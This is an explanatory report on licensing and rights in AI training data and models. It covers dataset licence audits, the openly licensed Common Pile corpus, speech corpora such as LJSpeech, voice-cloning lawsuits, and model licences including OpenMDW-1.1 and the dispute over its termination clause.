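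Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the project to 3,916 datasets and examined the terms of the original sources as well as the datasets' licences. Only 25% of the text datasets had non-commercial licences, but datasets containing 99.8% of the text tokens had at least one source with a non-commercial restriction. For 79% of the tokens, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with its sources' terms. A dataset counts as restricted if even one of its sources is, so the share of text that is itself restricted may be much lower than 99.8%.

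The newest audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026), examined 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. A few old datasets accounted for most of the missing licences. ImageNet-1K, an image collection with no declared licence, was used to train 243 models, 208 of which declared a licence of their own. Of the 15,678 chains that began with a share-alike dataset, only 739 (4.7%) ended with an application under share-alike terms.

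Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", but a missing licence label is not always a breach. A share-alike licence covers adaptations of a work, and a model may not count as an adaptation. The audit covers only popular models that name their datasets, and it counts a dataset once for every chain it belongs to, so widely used datasets dominate the percentages.

A dataset can also have an accurate licence label but lack the licence text. MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes on a work to include that text, and in their February 2026 audit Jewitt and colleagues found that 96.5% of 1,015 permissively labelled datasets lacked it. They argue that using such a dataset may fall outside the licence. This seems less serious than a false label, because an owner who tagged their own dataset "MIT" would probably struggle to argue that they had given no permission. The owner can also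 fix the omission by adding one file.

### A corpus built from open text

Kandpal and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by checking the rights in the items before building their corpus, the Common Pile, which draws on 30 sources of public-domain and openly licensed text. They accepted CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA and permissive software licences, and rejected licences that bar commercial use or adaptation. They used a source only when they were confident that its licence information came from the copyright owner, which ruled out several well-known collections.

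Web pages needed the most checking. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons notice, but such a notice may apply only to one photograph on an otherwise unlicensed page. They therefore inspected the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. For YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material under CC BY and transcribed 1.1 million videos with Whisper.

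An open licence settles only the copyright question, as the YouTube transcripts show. Longpre and colleagues say YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos whose owners chose a permissive licence. The transcripts make up less than 0.5% of the training mix, so leaving them out would probably change little.

The raw corpus is 7,558 GB, of which 4,775 GB (63%) is program code. Filtering reduced the corpus to 1,838 GB and the code to 260 GB. Patents then became the largest source, at 661 GB, but the team used only a quarter of them because models learned less from patents than from other text. Research papers from one collection, repeated six times, made up 27% of the final mix.

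Kandpal and colleagues compared the Common Pile with other corpora by training identical models of 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8% on seven tests. Models trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora averaged between 36.2% and 37.6%, and one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus, averaged 43.7%.

They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The table compares them with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, and with Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model that had far more training. The figures are average scores in per cent. Those in the middle two columns are calculated from the individual results.

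| Model | Training tokens | Nine knowledge and reasoning tests | Two coding tests | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 58.9 | 36.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 7B | 1 trillion | 59.9 | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 59.7 | 30.3 | 54.3 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 60.6 | 42.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 62.1 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 62.2 | 43.5 | 58.8 |
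| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 69.1 | 81.0 | 71.3 |

Comma's lead over the Llama models comes entirely from coding. On the other nine tests it is one or two points behind them on average, mostly because of HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, where the smaller Comma run scored 62.6% and Llama 76.2%. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that models do better on HellaSwag when trained on personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Still, the results are good evidence that a model trained on open text could be about as capable as those of 2023.

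It is less clear whether openly licensed text could support a much stronger model, because the supply is limited. The filtered Common Pile has roughly 460 billion tokens, at the rate of about four bytes per token implied by the team's figures, while Olmo 3's training mix has 5.9 trillion. The longer Comma run had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues say that a better mixture would probably have improved it. But the supply is growing, as about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

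Other teams have since built on the Common Pile or collected open text in other languages. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained only on the Common Pile. It scored best among the open models of its size that the researchers tested, but below the larger Comma models. For *The German Commons*, Gienapp and Schlatt (2025) gathered 154.56 billion tokens of German from 41 sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus with 36 billion tokens of Dutch that appear in no other training corpus, along with about 487 billion tokens of English, code, German and Danish.

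Such material can also be shared in ways other than open licensing. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* contrasts the Common Pile with Institutional Books, which follows a commons-based approach instead of the open-data model.

### Text written by closed models

Kandpal and colleagues also left out datasets written by language models. Such synthetic data is popular because a developer can ask a strong model thousands of questions and train a weaker one on the answers. Longpre and colleagues found that the datasets they audited had less than a thousandth as much synthetic text as encyclopaedia text in 2020, and a tenth as much by 2024, when OpenAI's models were the main source of the synthetic text.

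Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Suppose a researcher generates 50,000 answers with ChatGPT and publishes them under CC BY, and a company that has never used ChatGPT trains a rival model on them. A contract claim against the company would be difficult because only the researcher accepted OpenAI's terms. The researcher could argue that publishing a dataset does not compete with OpenAI. Mahari and colleagues write that OpenAI might respond that the rival model was foreseeable, or sue the company on other grounds, such as unfair competition. A copyright claim would require OpenAI to own copyright in the answers, which is doubtful in the United States because no human wrote them.

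Synthetic text raises a separate difficulty because the closed model that generated it learned from other people's writing. Kandpal and colleagues say nobody has established whether the publisher can release this text under any licence it chooses. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a small Turkish model, gives a licence for each public training dataset, but for its synthetic text it only refers to the terms of the companies whose models produced it.

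*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers tried to keep closed models' answers out of the data they generated. Their rule let closed models plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations, while open-weight models wrote the replies that Agaram would learn to imitate. But the last stage of pretraining included two public datasets that other people had made with closed models. One was a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The translation's dataset card gives the licence as GPL-3.0, although the original Alpaca data is under a non-commercial licence and its creators ask that models trained on it be used only for research.

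The software that turned scanned pages into text for Agaram also came with conditions. One tool's licence treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative, and another company's terms restrict training on its output without written permission. Text from the two tools made up 0.27% of the tokens in Agaram's main training stage and 0.89% in its last stage. That is hardly "substantial" training on the first tool's output, but as *Agaram 2.5B* describes the second company's restriction, it has no minimum amount.

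## LJSpeech and other openly licensed speech corpora

A speech corpus pairs recordings with transcripts. Developers use such corpora to train speech recognition systems, which turn speech into text, and text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which do the reverse. The rights are harder to trace than in a text corpus because every recording involves a reader as well as the author of the words being read.

Keith Ito made LJSpeech from audiobooks that a single reader, Linda Johnson, recorded in 2016 and 2017 for LibriVox, a volunteer project that reads public-domain books aloud. *The LJ Speech Dataset* (Ito, 2017) contains 13,100 clips, which average 6.6 seconds and total just under 24 hours. Johnson reads from seven non-fiction books published between 1884 and 1964. Each clip has two transcripts, one that follows the book and one that spells out numbers and abbreviations, so that "1813" becomes "eighteen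 thirteen".

Ito released version 1.0 of LJSpeech in July 2017. Version 1.1, from February 2018, differs only in leaving out 30 audio files that had no transcripts. A training program that works through the list of transcripts would never have opened those files, so the two versions should usually give the same results.

### The rights in LJSpeech

Five of the seven books appeared between 1884 and 1916, and their US copyrights have expired. The other two are President Roosevelt's Fireside Chats, from 1933 to 1942, and the Warren Commission's 1964 report on the assassination of President Kennedy. Both are in the public domain in the United States because US copyright doesn't cover works of the federal government. LibriVox's *Copyright and Public Domain* lists government works among the texts that volunteers may record.

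LibriVox checks only US law, because its files are on US servers, and leaves readers and listeners to check the law where they live. In most other countries, copyright lasts for 50 or 70 years after the author's death. Roosevelt died in 1945, so even a 70-year term ended at the end of 2015. But Francis Rolt-Wheeler, whom Ito credits with the 1910 book on biology, lived until 1960, so a 70-year term for his writing would last until the end of 2030. Many countries shorten the term for foreign works whose copyright has expired at home, which would probably put this book in the public domain there too.

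The Warren report's copyright status outside the US is less certain. According to notes to the US copyright statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *17 U.S.C. · Chapter 1*, the bar on copyright in US government works "is not intended to have any effect" on their protection abroad. ARL, an association of research libraries, writes that the US government may hold copyright in its works in other countries. If a country protected the report for 70 years from publication, copyright would last until the end of 2034. But a country that gives foreign works no more protection than they have at home might not protect the report at all.

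In practice the risk seems very small. The main possible claimant would be the US government, which has little apparent reason to object to people using single sentences from a report it published for everyone to read. A cautious developer could search the transcripts for passages from the report and drop those clips before training.

The copyright in a sound recording is separate from the copyright in the text, and many countries also give performers their own rights. LibriVox's volunteers agree to release their recordings into the public domain. German law, among others, does not let authors give up copyright completely, so a German court might treat the release as permission to use the recordings, which would probably make no difference to a reuser.

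Ito's contribution was to cut the recordings into clips and match them to the text. A program cut the recordings at silences, while the matching and a final check were manual. This work adds little that copyright could protect, since an accurate transcript repeats the words of the book, and Ito places the annotations in the public domain anyway. His request that people use the dataset "for good and not evil" is not a licence condition.

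Copyright does not cover Johnson's voice. Ito writes in the README that there are "no restrictions" on using the dataset, which is a fair summary of the US copyright position. But other laws protect a person's voice, even when no copyright applies.

### Public domain and CC0 labels

Ito's README describes LJSpeech as public domain in the United States "and likely other countries as well". Later catalogues describe its status differently. The speech-technology company audEERING lists the licence as CC0 in its catalogue entry, *ljspeech*. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for lj_speech* has "unlicense", a public-domain dedication for software, in its licence field and "Public Domain (LibriVox)" further down.

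Ito was describing what he believed the law to be, whereas CC0 takes effect only if an owner, whom Creative Commons' *CC0 1.0 Universal* calls the affirmer, applies it. Johnson could apply CC0 to her recordings and Ito to his annotations, but neither could apply it to the Warren report, and a catalogue cannot apply it to any of the three.

A developer in Germany who relies on the CC0 label might therefore wrongly think that someone had waived any German rights in the text. This is still a much milder error than most that Mahari and colleagues found in their audit, because Ito's own terms also allow any use.

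The Hugging Face card for LJSpeech adds a condition that does not come from Ito. Users agree not to try to identify the speakers, although the same card names Linda Johnson. Common Voice, a much larger corpus, has the same rule, which makes more sense there because most of its speakers are anonymous.

### How other corpora compare

The table compares LJSpeech with seven other corpora. Most of the figures and licences come from the comparison in *Hi-Fi Multi-Speaker English TTS Dataset* (Bakhturina, Lavrukhin and colleagues, 2021). The size of LibriSpeech comes from the paper *LibriTTS* (2019), the size of LibriTTS from OpenSLR, a site that hosts speech corpora, and the size of Common Voice from Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). The averages are hours divided by number of speakers.

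| Corpus | Hours | Speakers | Average per speaker | Licence or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LJSpeech | 24 | 1 | 24 hours | Public domain in the US |
| LibriSpeech | 982 | 2,484 | 24 minutes | CC BY 4.0 |
| LibriTTS | 585 | 2,456 | 14 minutes | CC BY 4.0 |
| Hi-Fi TTS | 292 | 10 | 29 hours | CC BY 4.0 |
| VCTK | 44 | 109 | 24 minutes | CC BY 4.0 |
| Common Voice 25.0, English | 3,766 | 99,724 | 2 minutes | CC0, plus the distributor's terms |
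| Blizzard 2013 | 319 | 1 | 319 hours | Non-commercial |
| Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings | About 300 | About 2,500 | 7 minutes | Kaitiakitanga licence |

Like LJSpeech, LibriSpeech, LibriTTS and Hi-Fi TTS are made from LibriVox audiobooks, but their compilers license them under CC BY, which requires credit. The license covers only what the compilers added, so someone who downloads the same audiobook from LibriVox doesn't have to credit anyone.

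Because LibriVox's original recordings were open, later teams could work from them instead of from each other's processed versions. LibriSpeech was made for training speech recognition, which does not need very high sound quality. LibriTTS returned to the LibriVox files to produce clips with a higher sampling rate, which suits speech synthesis better.

Bakhturina and colleagues repeated this more selectively. They started with 250 LibriVox readers who had each recorded at least 50 hours, measured the background noise and frequency range of their recordings, and kept ten readers. They then ran speech recognition on the clips and kept only those whose transcript matched the book exactly. This removed passages where a reader had changed a word or used another edition. Even so, they write that LibriVox recordings lag far behind professional ones.

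The Blizzard corpus contains over 300 hours of professional-quality recordings from one trained reader, but its licence bars commercial use, so a company that wants a single professional voice cannot simply replace LJSpeech with these better recordings.

### Common Voice and its distributor's terms

Common Voice is a Mozilla project in which volunteers read sentences aloud on a website and check each other's recordings. In December 2025, the whole collection held 38,932 hours in 289 languages (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, 2025). Version 26.0 added 598 hours (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, 2026).

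Common Voice is licensed under CC0, which, as Creative Commons explains, lets anyone distribute copies. Yet the datasheet for version 25.0 forbids users from re-hosting or re-sharing the dataset. Since October 2025, according to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Voice has been available only through the Mozilla Data Collective platform. Users have to create an account and accept the platform's terms.

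Those terms bind users as a contract, but they may not effectively ban redistribution. The terms of Mozilla Data Collective (2025) forbid hosting a dataset elsewhere "except as expressly permitted" by the dataset's own licence, and CC0 expressly permits it. Mozilla could argue that users also accepted the datasheet's ban.

Common Voice used to count as open data, but the current distribution arguably does not, even though it has the same licence label. Someone who finds an older copy on another site has not agreed to the terms.

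Mozilla designed Common Voice for speech recognition, and for years its recordings seemed too noisy and short for speech synthesis. That view began to look doubtful in 2022, when Ogun, Colotte and Vincent proposed a way to select recordings good enough for text-to-speech (TTS) in *Can We Use Common Voice to Train a Multi-Speaker TTS System?* Their method uses a program that estimates how listeners would rate each clip.

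In a 2023 discussion on Mozilla's forum, *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*, a contributor asked Mozilla to forbid voice cloning. They said they had persuaded family and friends to donate hours of speech when cloning still needed studio recordings. Others pointed out that CC0 does not allow such restrictions, and that for some languages Common Voice may be the only corpus available for building a speech synthesiser. One proposed a data trust, an organisation that would manage the recordings and let each donor choose which uses to allow.

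The objection about small languages is strong against a ban on all TTS but much weaker against a ban on cloning, because a model trained on many speakers can produce a voice that belongs to none of them. The current datasheet forbids identifying speakers, but its list of forbidden uses does not mention copying their voices.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the north of New Zealand, deliberately restricts access to its speech recordings, so they are not open data. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, which it shares under its own Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku Media decides who gets access, and users must respect Māori values and pass benefits back to the community. Its leaders feared that foreign companies would otherwise use the recordings to sell the language back to its own speakers.

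### Models trained on open speech

A developer can train a closed model on open data. The LJSpeech recordings are in the public domain and come with no conditions, so anyone may train a model on them and then sell it or keep it secret. The table shows what four TTS developers released.

| Model | Training data | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito's Tacotron (2017) | LJSpeech, public domain | Training and inference, MIT | Released |
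| VALL-E (2023) | LibriVox audiobooks, public domain | None | None |
| Kokoro-82M (2025) | Brief description only | Inference, Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B (2025) | Withheld | Inference, MIT and Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0, except the voice-cloning part |

Google described Tacotron in a research paper but did not release the model. Ito wrote his own version from the paper, trained it on LJSpeech and published the code and weights. It is one of the few speech models whose data, code and weights are all open to inspection. A developer worried about the clips from the Warren report can remove them and retrain the model on a single GPU.

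Microsoft trained VALL-E on about 60,000 hours of speech from LibriVox, so the recordings are as open as those in LJSpeech. But Microsoft released neither the code nor the weights, and a participant in the Common Voice discussion noted that the model's code repository was empty. Others can obtain the data and read the paper, but they have to write the training code and pay for the training themselves. VALL-E can imitate someone from a recording of about three seconds, and nearly every speaker in the corpora above has supplied at least that much.

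Kokoro-82M is popular because it has only 82 million weights and runs on ordinary computers. Its model card mentions a few hundred hours of training audio, including public-domain recordings, openly licensed recordings and synthetic speech from large companies' closed models, but gives too little detail for anyone to rebuild the dataset. A company's synthetic voice may also copy a real actor who agreed only to that company's use of their voice.

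Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, trained its model on about 2.5 million hours of publicly available audio, which it has not released. It made the release less open still by withholding the part of the model that turns a short recording into a new voice. It did this to prevent people from cloning others' voices without consent, not because of copyright. It supplies ready-made voices instead, some of them from VCTK.

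Licences can also differ within one project. Piper is an open-source TTS engine whose training code is under the GPL. It offers many voices, including one trained on LJSpeech. Another English voice, Lessac, was trained on the Blizzard recordings, which are licensed for non-commercial use, and volunteers fine-tuned it to make several other voices. A voice whose listed dataset is openly licensed may therefore have started from weights trained on restricted recordings.

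The Open Home Foundation, which now maintains Piper, has begun publishing more of its own data. *Open Home Foundation TTS Datasets on Mozilla Data Collective* describes 23 datasets in several languages, each with scripted recordings from a single speaker.

### Control over one's own voice

In much of the United States, the right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, image and voice. The right belongs to the speaker, even if someone else owns the recording. CC0 affects it only if the speaker applied CC0. Creative Commons warns that commercial use of a work that includes someone else's voice may require that person's permission.

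Lehrman v. Lovo, a federal case in New York, shows how copyright and publicity rights differ. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. Their clients used false names and turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells artificial voices. Lehrman's client allegedly told him that the recordings were for "research purposes", according to Tushnet's *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025). Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) reports that Lovo then sold clones of the actors' voices to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

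The actors made 16 claims. In July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken let the claims for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity go ahead, and dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims (Loeb & Loeb, *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, 2025). The actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen (2025), add that a claim under New York's deceptive business practices law and one copyright claim also survived, and that the judge let the actors rewrite another copyright claim.

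Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* explains why the clones did not infringe copyright. The court held that copyright protects particular expression, not something as abstract as a voice. US copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds themselves, so a clone that speaks new sentences does not copy them, however similar it sounds. Whether a company may copy recordings to train a model is a separate copyright question.

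The case may never produce a final ruling. Lovo asked the court to dismiss the actors' revised claims, and the judge scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026. But Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells off a company's assets, and the judge paused the case on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo reported assets of only $245,224, so there will be little money for the actors to collect even if they win. It reported debts of $17,788, which can include little for a possible award to them.

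Several state statutes mention voices directly. New York's Civil Rights Law lets a living person sue anyone who uses their voice for advertising or trade without written consent. A California statute covers the knowing commercial use of a person's voice, and the state's courts also recognise claims over deliberate imitations. A federal appeals court accepted such a claim in 1988, after Ford hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in an advertisement. A person whose voice is cloned can therefore bring a case in California whether the clone counts as their own voice or as an imitation.

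Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is the most relevant to people who release models. It covers simulated voices and also applies to anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without authorisation. A model trained on thousands of speakers probably has a different main purpose, but a model trained only on LJSpeech can speak in one voice, Johnson's. The outcome would then depend on whether she authorised it, even if the weights carry an MIT licence.

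Courts are now hearing many more of these disputes. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge refused to throw out a suit by David Greene, a former radio host, over a voice in Google's NotebookLM. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that a judge in Massachusetts let musicians continue a case against the music generator Suno under the publicity laws of more than a dozen states. Both judges decided only that the claims are plausible enough to continue.

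Other plaintiffs object to the training itself, even if no product sounds like them. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) describes cases by audiobook narrators and others against Google and Meta. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) covers claims that companies collected users' recordings without consent. In Europe, a recording of an identifiable speaker is also personal data, which carries separate duties.

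### What a LibriVox reader agreed to

LibriVox tells its volunteers that people may use their recordings "however they wish". Its examples include selling the recordings on CD, remixing them into music, and playing them in the background of a pornographic film. Users don't have to credit the reader or pay anything. A reader who accepted this would find it very hard to object on copyright grounds if someone copied the recordings into LJSpeech or trained a model on them. Unlike Lehrman and Sage, the reader also has no contract that limits the recordings to research.

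It is less clear whether the reader also agreed to a synthetic copy of their voice. The narrower reading, that the reader agreed only to uses of the recording, seems better. LibriVox explains the public domain as a matter of copyright, and its volunteers release "the audio files". Every example on its list involves playing, selling or altering a recording that the reader made, and none involves using the reader's voice to produce words they never said. A developer could still argue that "however they wish" includes everything, especially as LibriVox adds that volunteers "really have to let go". In New York, the developer would also have to show that a general policy of this kind counts as written consent.

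LibriVox readers disagree about the use of their recordings to make synthetic voices. In a forum thread called *Synthetic voices from Librivox recordings*, the reader Andy Minter wrote that he would be glad if somebody could turn "an honest penny" from his readings. Another participant thought that understanding the public domain in theory was different from facing its practical effects, and a third wondered whether some volunteers knew what they had agreed to.

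The suggested citation on Ito's website lists Johnson as a co-author of LJSpeech, while the one in the README names only Ito. Neither source records Johnson's permission to synthesize her voice. A researcher who trains a model on LJSpeech to test a method is unlikely to face a publicity claim, because most right-of-publicity laws concern commercial use. A company that uses the synthetic voice in an advertisement takes a much larger risk.

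The surest solution is to ask the speaker for consent. When Bakhturina and colleagues chose a voice for a text-to-speech (TTS) application, they asked for the speaker's written consent even though the recordings were already in the public domain, and they urged other developers to do the same. Kyutai's *Terms of Use* for voice donors state in advance that the recordings are for an open dataset, possibly under CC0, and for training TTS models.

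## Licence terms on models and how they pass to derived models

Chae and colleagues found that most popular models on Hugging Face have permissive licences. However, some of the strongest models have custom licences that limit who may use them or how.

### Permissive licences, with and without additions

The MIT License lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" if copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Under Apache 2.0, anyone who passes on a work must also mark the files they changed and keep the credits in any NOTICE file. Apache 2.0 also grants a patent licence, which ends if the licensee sues anyone on the claim that the work infringes a patent. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under MIT in January 2025, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0.

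Both licences are older than open-weight models. MIT covers software and "associated documentation files", and model weights, which are files of numbers, aren't clearly either. A court would probably apply the licence to weights anyway, because a developer who labels a model "MIT" plainly means to let people use it.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which Willison quotes. Any commercial product that uses K2 and has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its user interface. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Maffulli (2025) raised the clause on an Open Source Initiative mailing list. Badgeware is software whose licence requires users to display its maker's name or logo.

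The clause is short but hard to apply. Duan (2025), replying to Maffulli, asked whether it covers someone who uses Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trains their own model on the cleaned data. Duan also asked what counts as a "derivative work" of a model and how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing.

Moonshot's licence for K3 is stricter than its licence for K2. According to the blog Interconnected, a company that wants to sell access to K3 as a cloud service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million a year. K2's threshold was $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, and a company above it only had to display a name. Interconnected calls the K3 threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. K3 therefore has a use-restricted licence, although the restriction may never affect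 a hospital or university that runs the model for itself.

Mistral, the French developer, uses different licences for different models. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that the Mistral 3 family is under Apache 2.0, while some other Mistral models have a licence that bars any commercial supply. Knowing who developed a model is therefore not enough to know its licence terms.

### Community licences and banned uses

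Meta's Llama 4 Community License (2025) is free for nearly everyone, but a company needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before Llama 4 came out. Only that month counts, so the requirement applies to a handful of Meta's largest rivals but not to a start-up that passes the threshold later.

Anyone who distributes Llama 4 or a product containing it must include a copy of the licence agreement and display "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its outputs to make another model and then release that model, its name must begin with "Llama". They must also follow a separate policy that lists prohibited uses and withholds rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union.

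According to IntuitionLabs, the Llama 2 licence restricted the use of the model's outputs to improve other AI models. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models still has a similar restriction, and does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

The OpenRAIL-M licence, one of the Responsible AI Licences, has no revenue or user threshold. Its banned uses include medical advice and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who passes the model on must include the same bans in their own terms as an enforceable provision. The licence defines derivatives broadly, including a new model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly.

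Nvidia has moved towards simpler terms. The older NVIDIA Open Model License attached additional conditions to models derived from Nvidia's models. An agreement Nvidia published in April 2026 allows commercial use and derivative works and claims no ownership of outputs. In May 2026 Nvidia announced that future releases in several of its model families would use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models.

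The table compares the main terms. The last column lists the lawsuits that cost a licensee some or all of their rights.

| Licence | Limits on use or users | What must accompany copies | Lawsuits that end rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Licence text and copyright notice | None |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Licence text, notices, marks on changed files | Patent suits end the patent licence |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | None | Agreement and notices | Patent or copyright suits end all rights |
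| Kimi K2 | Large products must display its name | Licence text and copyright notice | None |
| Llama 4 | 700-million-user clause; prohibited uses | Agreement, notice, "Built with Llama" | Any intellectual property suit, even over outputs |
| OpenRAIL-M | List of banned uses | Licence, with the bans as enforceable terms | Patent suits |

### Copyright or contract

How far these terms bind depends on whether copyright protects weights. US copyright probably doesn't protect them, for the reasons Henderson and Lemley give, but no court has decided the question. Meta acted as though weights were protected in March 2023, when it sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded leaked weights of the first LLaMA model. GitHub removed the program.

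If copyright applies, a licence condition can bind even a user who never signed anything with the owner. Meeker's *Conditions and Implied Licenses* describes a case in which the US Navy had no express licence agreement with a software company because the deal had gone through a reseller. The Navy's permission to copy the software depended on using a licence-tracking program. The Navy made copies without using the program, and the court held that this was infringement.

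If the licence is only a contract, it matters whether the user accepted it. Meta makes Hugging Face users agree to its licence and give their contact details before they can download Llama, which is good evidence of acceptance. But other users have posted copies that anyone can download without agreeing to anything. Someone who gets the weights that way may have no contract with Meta.

Contract remedies are also weaker. Courts usually compensate the injured party for what it lost through the breach, and Moonshot would struggle to put a figure on its loss from a missing "Kimi K2" label. A US defendant could also argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract that only duplicates copyright's protections, a question on which appeals courts disagree.

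In Europe, Mistral could also try to rely on the database right, but Moonshot, as a Chinese company, could not.

A licence can include contractual promises that are enforceable even if nobody owns copyright in the weights. Meta's licence, for example, requires a licensee to delete Llama and stop using it once the agreement ends, and Meta could sue for breach of that promise. The MIT licence contains no such promise, so a developer whose weights are not protected by copyright could do little about someone who removed the notice.

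### OpenMDW-1.1, clause by clause

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) to cover a whole release with a single licence, instead of the separate ones that White and colleagues recommend. Mike Dolan, the foundation's senior vice-president for legal matters, explains in *For Approval* (2026), his submission to the Open Source Initiative, that academic researchers found it hard to work out which licence to use for each part.

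The foundation released version 1.0 in 2025 and version 1.1 in May 2026. The OpenMDW project's *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026) counts 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers under either version. Dolan reports that Nvidia had put 19 models under version 1.1 by August.

A person accepts the agreement by "exercising rights granted" under it. This wording suits copyright better than contract. If no right protects the weights, a user could argue that running them required no permission, so the user exercised no granted right and never accepted the agreement.

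The OpenMDW licence covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models and "all related artifacts" that the developer provides under it, such as data, documents and software. The developer decides what to include, so a release containing only weights can carry the same licence as a complete release. An OpenMDW label therefore does not show that a model has open code or open data.

The grant lets people deal in these materials without restriction under any copyright, patent, database right or trade secret in them. Because the developer gives permission under all of these rights, no one has to decide which of them exist in weights.

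Anyone who distributes materials licensed under OpenMDW must include a copy of the agreement and the relevant notices. They don't have to mark their changes or publish modified weights, so a company can fine-tune an OpenMDW model, keep the modified weights private and sell access to the model.

Under the termination clause, anyone who files, maintains or voluntarily joins a lawsuit asserting that the materials infringe a patent or copyright loses every right under the agreement, unless they were responding to a corresponding suit against them. The clause also covers lawsuits against parties other than the developer, such as a company that uses the model. Version 1.0 had the same clause for patents only, and Dolan describes the addition of copyright as the one substantive change.

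OpenMDW places no restrictions on outputs, so a developer can use an OpenMDW model to write training data for a rival model. If the original model were licensed under OpenRAIL-M instead, the rival would count as a derivative. If it were licensed under Meta's terms, the rival would have to carry the name "Llama".

The last paragraphs disclaim warranties and liability, and make the recipient "solely responsible" for clearing the rights of others, obtaining any consents and investigating what the materials contain. Recipients of most open-weight models cannot do this, because the developer has not disclosed the training data.

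### The dispute over termination

Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026, and the objections began within an hour. Fontana (2026), a lawyer at Red Hat who once served on the Initiative's board, pointed out that Apache 2.0 ends only patent licences, and only when someone sues over patents. In his example, a programmer who discovers that a model reproduces their code and sues would lose their rights under version 1.1 to the model and to any related software that came with it.

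Chestek (2026), who also practises open-source law, was concerned about developers whose code ends up inside a release. If an OpenMDW release includes someone else's MIT-licensed package and the model's developer has removed the MIT notice, the package's author could sue only by giving up the model.

Dolan replied that the author would keep every legal remedy, including damages and an injunction, and would lose only their licence to the model. He said OpenMDW also could not affect the MIT licence on the package, because the author grants that permission directly. He found a precedent in OCLC-2.0, an older licence the Initiative had approved, which ends when a licensee starts any intellectual property suit against a contributor over the program.

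Chestek's main answer was that a company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, but can infringe a copyright only by copying. She replied to Dolan that the clause makes a blameless developer give something up because of what may have been a deliberate, unlawful act.

Dolan thought a developer in that position would not want to keep using the model. He compared the clause to the dispute over SCO, a software company that claimed Linux infringed its copyright while it continued to distribute Linux. Dolan worked at IBM when SCO sued the company. In his view, nobody should be able to exploit a work while telling a court that the work is unlawful.

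Dolan is right that the clause does not prevent anyone from suing, but he is less convincing about the consequences for those who do. A company may have built a product on the model before discovering the infringement, and replacing the model could take months.

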